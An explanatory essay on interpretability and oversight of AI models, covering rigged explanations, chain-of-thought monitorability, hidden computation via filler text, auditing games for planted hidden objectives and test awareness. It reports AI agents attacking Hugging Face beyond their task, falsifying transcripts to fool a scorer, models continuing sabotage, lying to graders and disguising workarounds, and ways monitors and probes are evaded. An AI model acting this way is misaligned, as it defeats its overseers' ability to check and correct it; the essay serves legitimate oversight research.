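The trick works because both methods query a model with altered copies of a case. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to every feature, and SHAP replaces some features with typical values from elsewhere in the data. Many copies look unlike any real person, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in employment. Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise the copies. Their system sent real cases to the racist model and anything that looked like a copy to a model that ignored race and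 used an irrelevant feature. Since LIME fits its formula to the outputs for the copies, it described the model that ignored race. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and its weight on the irrelevant feature from 0 to 0.42.

The table gives results for three datasets. An explanation counts as misled if the attack moved the top ranking from the sensitive feature to the harmless one.

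| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased model, in the version built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased model in every real case. SHAP was harder to fool because its feature scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the total over several features.

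Slack and colleagues' attack requires someone to rig the model deliberately, and it hides the bias only from people who rely on the explanations. An auditor who compared decisions about real defendants of different races would notice the bias at once, and so would anyone who read the code. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. But to an ordinary user, an explanation from a rigged model still looks exactly like an explanation from one that hasn't been rigged.

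### One refusal, several correct explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the standard methods leave enough choice that a lender may be able to avoid giving an awkward reason without cheating. They contrast cooperative settings, such as when a developer is looking for faults, with adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. For example, a refused applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, which the lender would rather not supply.

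According to Bordt and colleagues, there is no single true account of how much each feature contributed to a complicated model's decision. LIME and SHAP measure different things, and nothing in the model determines which is the right one to measure. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the people who serve as SHAP's baseline and the model itself. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black box allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where they made the same prediction.

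In the loan example, the choice of baseline alone can hide a reason. Suppose the refused applicant is young, and young applicants have on average an income of 40, a debt of 12 and 2 years in work, for an average z of 0.2.

| Feature | SHAP value against all applicants | SHAP value against young applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Years employed | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | −1.4 | −0.8 |

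Both columns are correct, and both lead to the applicant's score of −0.6. But the model's weight on years employed puts young people at a disadvantage, and the second column doesn't show this because the other young applicants share the disadvantage. An applicant who suspected age discrimination would find no evidence of it there. Publishing the formula would prevent this, since anyone could then see the weight of 0.2.

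Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the lender's explanations and query the model with cases she chooses. She would have to query the model even to check that an explanation matches it, and if she can do that, she can test for discrimination directly. They add that a society that wants to give lenders no discretion has to forbid black boxes and require interpretable models. This objection is deeper than Slack and colleagues' attack, because even an examiner with all the code and data couldn't call the lender's choice of explanation method wrong.

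The lender's ability to choose among explanations is less of a problem for counterfactual explanations. The sentence "With debt of 14 thousand, you would have been approved" is either true or false, and an applicant can act on it even if the lender picked it from a hundred alternatives. But it can't rule out discrimination. The applicant can't query the model to check for that, so an examiner would have to.

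### Planting a hint

A language model's reasoning trace seems to avoid these choices, since the model writes it before it answers. But researchers can't compare the trace line by line with the computation inside the network, so they test it through the model's behaviour. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test that uses planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint probably caused the switch. A second language model then judges whether each trace acknowledges the hint. Searching for keywords would be less reliable, since a trace can repeat a hint that had no influence.

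If a model answers 100 questions, switches to the hinted option on 20, and acknowledges the hint in 8 of those 20 traces, its score is 40%. In the other 12 cases, the trace might contain a plausible chemistry argument for C and no mention of the professor. A few switches may be due to chance, because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. Chance switches make traces look less faithful than they are.

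*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. However, the experiment used only hints that invited the model to flatter the user. Other researchers found that reasoning traces were often unfaithful even without planted hints. Researchers can also test a trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rephrasing it. If the answer stays the same after half the steps are removed, the model probably didn't depend on those steps.

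*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to consider C, and the trace might then accurately record the chemistry that determined its answer. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", because every short account of a long computation leaves something out, but it is less reassuring to an overseer. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans would want to know whether the mention of a neighbourhood had changed the outcome, even if all the reasons in the trace were real.

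Another test, used in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), doesn't use hints. A predictor reads a model's answer and trace for one question, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered version. For example, if the trace gives debt as the reason for rejecting an applicant, the predictor should expect the model to approve the same applicant without the debt. If the trace makes such predictions more accurate, it contains information about how the model decides.

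### Better answers after counting to 100

A trace contains only the reasoning that the model puts into words. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda measured how much 13 leading models could gain from text that contained no reasoning. They gave the models problems such as multiplying two four-digit numbers and made them answer immediately. In some runs, they inserted a fixed sequence before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it held no information about any of them.

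Many models did better with filler text. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The gains occurred probably because a language model computes new activations for every word or number in its text, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation. In one open-weight model, Baherwani and colleagues could read the correct answer from the activations more accurately with a list of animals as filler than with no filler.

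On one task the gain persisted even when the filler had no access to the question, so that can't explain all of the benefit. Some of it may come from a shift in what the model attends to.

Baherwani and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 a second, unannounced task, which was to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. This required the model to check a number it had not yet written. Filler raised its success on these cases from 33.5% to 44.5%, and the model multiplied as well as before on the rest. Filler did not significantly help with two harder rules, and attempts to train another model to make lasting use of filler failed.

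These gains are small next to those from ordinary written reasoning, the tasks are artificial, and no model in the experiment hid misconduct from a monitor. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do useful work that no reader of the trace would find, so a monitor can't assume the trace is complete. It is not yet known how much a model can do this way before it has to write something down.

### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

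Many safety researchers reply that a trace doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face admitted in its trace that it was exceeding its task, which was useful whatever else the trace left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In a subset of runs selected as likely to go wrong, the model considered the permitted scope in every trace but still often attacked targets outside it.

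A model's reasoning trace sometimes shows what it did more accurately than its answer does. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic gave its models unfinished work in which an AI had already begun to undermine a research project. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did so, its outputs were also much more likely to be inconsistent with its reasoning, so a supervisor who read only the outputs would have missed the evidence.

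The property that matters for catching misconduct is therefore monitorability, which is whether a monitor who reads the trace can correctly identify some particular thing about the model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. There are three main kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
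- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

Researchers combine the share of real misconduct a monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would catch all misconduct but also flag every innocent case. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the two shares, called the g-mean, and OpenAI reports its square. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones has a squared g-mean of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that always raises the alarm gets 1 × 0 = 0.

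*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. A trace might follow the computation closely in shorthand that no monitor understands, or give a false account of most of the reasoning and still include a confession. The paper recommends that developers who make claims about oversight state which property they tested and what text the monitor saw. The text matters because a good result for full traces may not hold for the summaries that many customers see.

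A good average monitorability score can also hide an important asymmetry. A reasoning trace that shows no misconduct is only weak evidence that the model behaved well, even though a trace that admits misconduct is strong evidence that it occurred. A clean trace becomes weaker evidence as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop occurred because Astra's traces were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap narrowed, and on several tests it largely closed for long traces.

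The gap didn't close on two tests. In one, adding a patient's own opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its traces justified them with what looked like independent reasons, as in the unfaithful cases of the hint experiment. Yet Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The other test used programming tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

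Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of that improvement is not reassuring, because Astra scored higher on one test by being worse at hiding a violation. For both models, monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

Two further changes affect how far anyone can rely on the traces. With reasoning switched off, Astra solved many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its traces. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When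 told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

The desk example is less alarming than it looks because the question needed little more than recall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still produce some that a monitor can read. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test. Greater control is therefore a warning sign, but it can't be used to measure how much a monitor will miss.

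The cause of the decline is uncertain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI is fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure on the traces in training, and that it told Axios the sparser writing was unintentional. Mills also mentions a report in The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Shorter reasoning does not necessarily explain the decline, since *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that training models to reason more briefly can leave faithfulness and monitorability intact. Developers still have reasons to want shorter traces, which cost less to run and, as Baherwani and colleagues point out, leave rivals less to copy.

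OpenAI released Astra because its tests found the model more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found references to being tested in Astra's traces in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest, and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. If a future model recognised tests just as often but didn't write it down, evaluators might take the same low rate as evidence of good behaviour.

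OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring to keep getting harder, writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought, and the company is investigating monitors that read activations instead.

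## Does access to a model's inside find problems that outside tests miss?

OpenAI's interest in monitors that read activations makes sense only if looking inside a model reveals problems that outside tests would miss. Researchers test this with auditing games. One group plants a fault in a model and trains it to conceal the fault, and auditors who haven't been told what the fault is try to find it with different kinds of access to the model. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether the auditors found it, which isn't possible in a real audit.

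### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly, even when the score was wrong.

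*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. Its training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but another was a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could easily notice that the model added chocolate to recipes without discovering why.

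*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success with this model had depended crucially on access to its training data. An auditor with the data can search it for anything suspicious and find the invented paper. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is outside-the-box access, and it doesn't require seeing the model's weights.

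A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of access. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave the agents a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few features from a long list it has learned. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the model's own training data, but failed when the documents about the invented paper were left out of the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the data.

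### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing on one rigged model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

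The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would have to follow up nine false leads. The agent made 16 attempts on each model, or 896 with each set of tools.

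| Tools | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated behaviour test | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

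The three best tools use only what the model writes. One, text completion, drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third, prefilling, makes the model begin its reply with particular words. In each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts and gives the results to the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom made good use of them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

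The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty did worst because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

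The averages hide some differences, as two of the behaviours show. Some models criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever a specific law came up. In one version, with chat alone, the agent found this in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8, because it showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

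No white-box tool helped to find the other behaviour, favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent exposed it in 14 or 15 attempts out of 16, depending on how the model had learned it, by making the model write the user's messages. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent claimed to work at different companies and compared the answers.

The agent also had trouble using good evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert or a more capable agent might have followed it up. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that agents may make better use of a tool's evidence as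 they improve.

The ranking therefore shows that an auditor with a limited budget got more from inventive prompting, not that activations contain less information than outputs. The best tools in the experiment count as black-box, but they require control over the raw text that goes into the model. Ordinary customers don't have that control, and an auditor without it couldn't use those tools. Only the chat-only condition matches what people can do in a chat window.

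The ranking also doesn't hold for every kind of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Inside access should help most in such a case, because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

The most worrying result comes from the models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles one that developed a fault by accident. If it is one of the models trained this way, neither inventive prompting nor current white-box tools would help an auditor much.

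### Turning an activation into sentences

One reason white-box tools did poorly is that their output is long and hard to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences instead, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, and works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation at one word, in one layer.
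2. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes in this activation and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the difference between the original and the reconstruction smaller.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is the average of the squared distance between them:

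error = average of |h − ĥ|²

Researchers compare this with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share recovered = 1 − error / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average activation were 0.2 and 0.4. A reconstruction of 0.4 and 0.6 has a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Guessing the average would give an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The reconstruction's error is a quarter of that, so the description has recovered 75% of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders recovered 60% to 80%.

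The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, with the original activation as the right answer. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. When a description leads to a better reconstruction, training makes that description more likely. The idea is that the reconstructor can only recover the activation if the description contains what was in it.

However, this objective doesn't require a description to be readable or true. At first, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each one, and they trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. The main training started from these guesses and improved on them.

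*How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced the initial guesses with entirely implausible ones in experiments on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started from plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true. Similarly, a rule about postcodes can reproduce a lender's refusals without describing the lender's model.

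Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence from other checks. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the descriptions included "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the descriptions must have captured some, but not all, of what the model was using.

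Many details in the descriptions are still false. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring words. But they could check claims only against the text, which can't show whether the model suspects a trick. The verbaliser is itself a black box and might have added the suspicion on its own.

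The method also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every step of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a complete reading practical only for transcripts of up to roughly 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce much longer ones.

### Back to the hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on the model with the hidden aim. This time they trained the autoencoder only on general text, and the auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could not see the model's training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe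 and then read in the autoencoder's descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models.

This is the clearest case so far of activations revealing a planted secret that prompting usually missed. Still, the agent failed about six times in seven, and the autoencoder helped it find the reason for the odd behaviours but not significantly more of the behaviours themselves. The researchers also had help from earlier work, which had located features about reward-model bias in the layer they read. When they read a later layer, the descriptions didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

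They also revised the grading rules of the earlier experiment to give credit for evidence from inside the model. That seems fair, because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but the change makes the scores harder to compare with earlier ones. When agents could search the documents the model had first trained on, they often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder was no help.

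Real faults have been at least as informative as planted ones. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Anyone could see this from outside the model, but not what caused it. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, despite the English question, well before it began to answer. Researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples.

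Descriptions can also help distinguish a mistake from a deception. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only when it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces influences through the network, supported the account of how the model reached its answer.

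The descriptions looked worse for Claude Mythos Preview, which used a programming shortcut that its instructions had forbidden and falsely stated in its code that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the statement was a way to mislead whoever graded the work. A careful reader of the code could have caught both the violation and the false statement, but the output contained nothing about a grader.

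### Unspoken signs that a model has recognised a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. They produced descriptions for 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test.

Anthropic tested whether the model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although the model's output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested.

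These percentages don't measure how often the model "believed" it was being tested. The method counts a response as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so even a small error rate adds up. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999^50). The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore more informative than any single percentage. The method can also miss awareness. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model's own text mentioned the test more often than the descriptions did, probably because the 50 points seldom landed on the relevant passage.

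Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the questions in eleven evaluations to sound more like messages from real users, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, and testers can use it to find out which evaluations look artificial to a model.

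The best example of inside access changing a test result is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in its system card and summarised in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The model did nothing wrong in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80 of them. Researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, for instance by comparing its activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from those directions, it misbehaved in 0% to 5% of cases in most versions of the experiment, and in up to 8% or 9% at the highest. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

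Henry concludes that the test alone gave a misbehaviour rate of zero and that looking inside the model showed otherwise. Henry is right about the rate, but what the model said had already given testers reason not to rely on it. Inside access let them estimate how the model would behave without the suspicion that it was being tested. The estimate wasn't especially alarming, since the previous model had misbehaved in about 11% of cases. Anthropic also thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, rather than making it pretend to have them.

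### Two laboratories change direction

So far, access to a model's inside has helped testers explain and reinterpret what they could already see more than it has helped them find faults they couldn't. Researchers have used it to trace strange behaviour to its source in the training data and to show that some test results are less reassuring than they look. It has not yet proved better than good prompting at finding unknown behaviour across a wide range of models. This is consistent with the recent decisions of two leading interpretability teams to set aside the goal of complete understanding and work on narrower problems.

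Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judged these by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, but the team found that it couldn't tell from better scores what the autoencoders were useful for. The autoencoders gave weak results on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this mostly proved false. Using the features to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly.

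Neel Nanda's team now chooses a measurable task first and tries the simplest method that might work. Its leading example is steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, because this solved a real problem with only a partial understanding of the model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that detect one kind of information in a model's activations.

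One commenter on the announcement objected that the greatest scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have justified his work by its likely uses. Another, a long-standing sceptic, thought the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable. The first comment gives some reason to keep studying the basic science, but no reason for an auditor to rely on it before it is ready. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the more ambitious goal could succeed with time and investment.

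Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the decline in monitorability that OpenAI found in Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs activation-based monitors, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

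Nanda has argued that an unreliable monitor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from other monitors. Suppose a program that reads traces misses 20 of 100 dangerous actions, and one that reads activations misses 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 10. But if the second program misses everything the first one misses, it adds only false alarms. The case for reading activations therefore depends less on the monitor's overall score than on how well it works when the trace looks innocent.

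That is also where someone might try to defeat it. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers made a probe miss every case, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer who trains a model until its probe stops detecting problems could do the same by accident, and would then lose the independent evidence the probe was meant to provide.

Some researchers are more optimistic. The interpretability company Goodfire says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Its evidence comes from what it calls preliminary audits, and it has not begun complete ones at that scale. Even if the claim is right, an auditor would still have to work out how millions of understandable parts combine to produce a particular decision.

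### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

Outside investigators had to rely on text to explain a serious failure, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board.

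The traces showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that this was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. People often want to look inside a model to answer questions about motive like this one, but here the traces contained a detailed answer.

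The records were not completely trustworthy, because the agents tried to falsify their transcripts on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Redwood Research notes in its edition of the report that the agents tried to disguise the record of their actions but didn't seem to be trying to change their reasoning. So the reasoning traces may have been more reliable than the action logs, the opposite of what many people would expect.

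The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal OpenAI model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", according to a statement quoted in the comments on the LessWrong edition. The investigators therefore couldn't run black-box experiments on the model or inspect its activations. For instance, they couldn't give it a solvable task, or remove the message board, to see whether it would still attack.

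Henry points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages, and says the model looked unreadable "because it went unread". Henry concedes that current tools struggle with agents' long tasks. Over a thousand very long transcripts would have been too much for a natural language autoencoder to read in full, but investigators could have used one on the moments when agents decided to join.

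A simpler safeguard might have been enough. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running at the time. This is OpenAI's own estimate, but it is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

Activations might still show whether agents that expressed no doubts had also recognised that the attack was out of bounds, which the transcripts can't show. Nobody needs to have saved the activations at the time, because a model produces practically the same ones when it processes the same text again. The model was encrypted, which suggests that OpenAI kept the weights and could still run the saved transcripts through them.

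## Does understanding a neural network make it easier to change?

Developers look inside models partly to repair them. Unlike the readable pneumonia model, a neural network has no separate term for asthma, so an editor must first find which weights or activations produce a behaviour. If understanding makes change easier, edits based on such findings should work better, or do less damage, than edits made without knowledge of the network's internals.

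### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues searched for such facts by causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations.
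2. They add random noise to the words "The Space Needle" as the model reads them, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved activation, at one word in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried the fact.

They repeated the third step for every word and layer, on about 1,000 facts. As expected, activations at the end of the sentence mattered, because the model is about to produce its answer there. More surprisingly, activations in the middle layers at the last word of the subject ("Needle") also mattered. Most of this second effect came from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each word separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name.

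Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a lookup table. The matrix W receives a vector k that represents the subject and returns a vector Wk that carries facts about it. To make it return a new vector v instead, the simplest edit is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Here kᵀ is k laid out as a row, and k·k is its squared length. This is a rank-one change, so everything it adds to the matrix's output lies along a single direction, v − Wk. For the Space Needle, the output is now exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k). If k·x is zero, the output stays the same, and if k·x is a fifth of k·k, the output changes by a fifth as much as it does for the Space Needle. The full version of ROME also takes into account which inputs are common in ordinary text and changes their outputs less. To find v, ROME starts with a trial vector and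 adjusts it by gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, until the model answers "Paris".

On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in practically every test, and in 96% of rephrased questions. For questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit and 40% after fine-tuning a layer on the new fact. It looked as if finding where the model stored a fact had made it possible to change that fact with little effect on others.

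Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the location were the reason for ROME's success, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. They edited facts in many layers of another model, GPT-J, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but tracing didn't help to choose it. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, the relationship was weak at most.

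Both results can be true because each layer in these networks adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. An editor can therefore add "Paris" at many points, including in a layer that did nothing to produce "Seattle", just as someone can redirect a parcel at any depot on its route.

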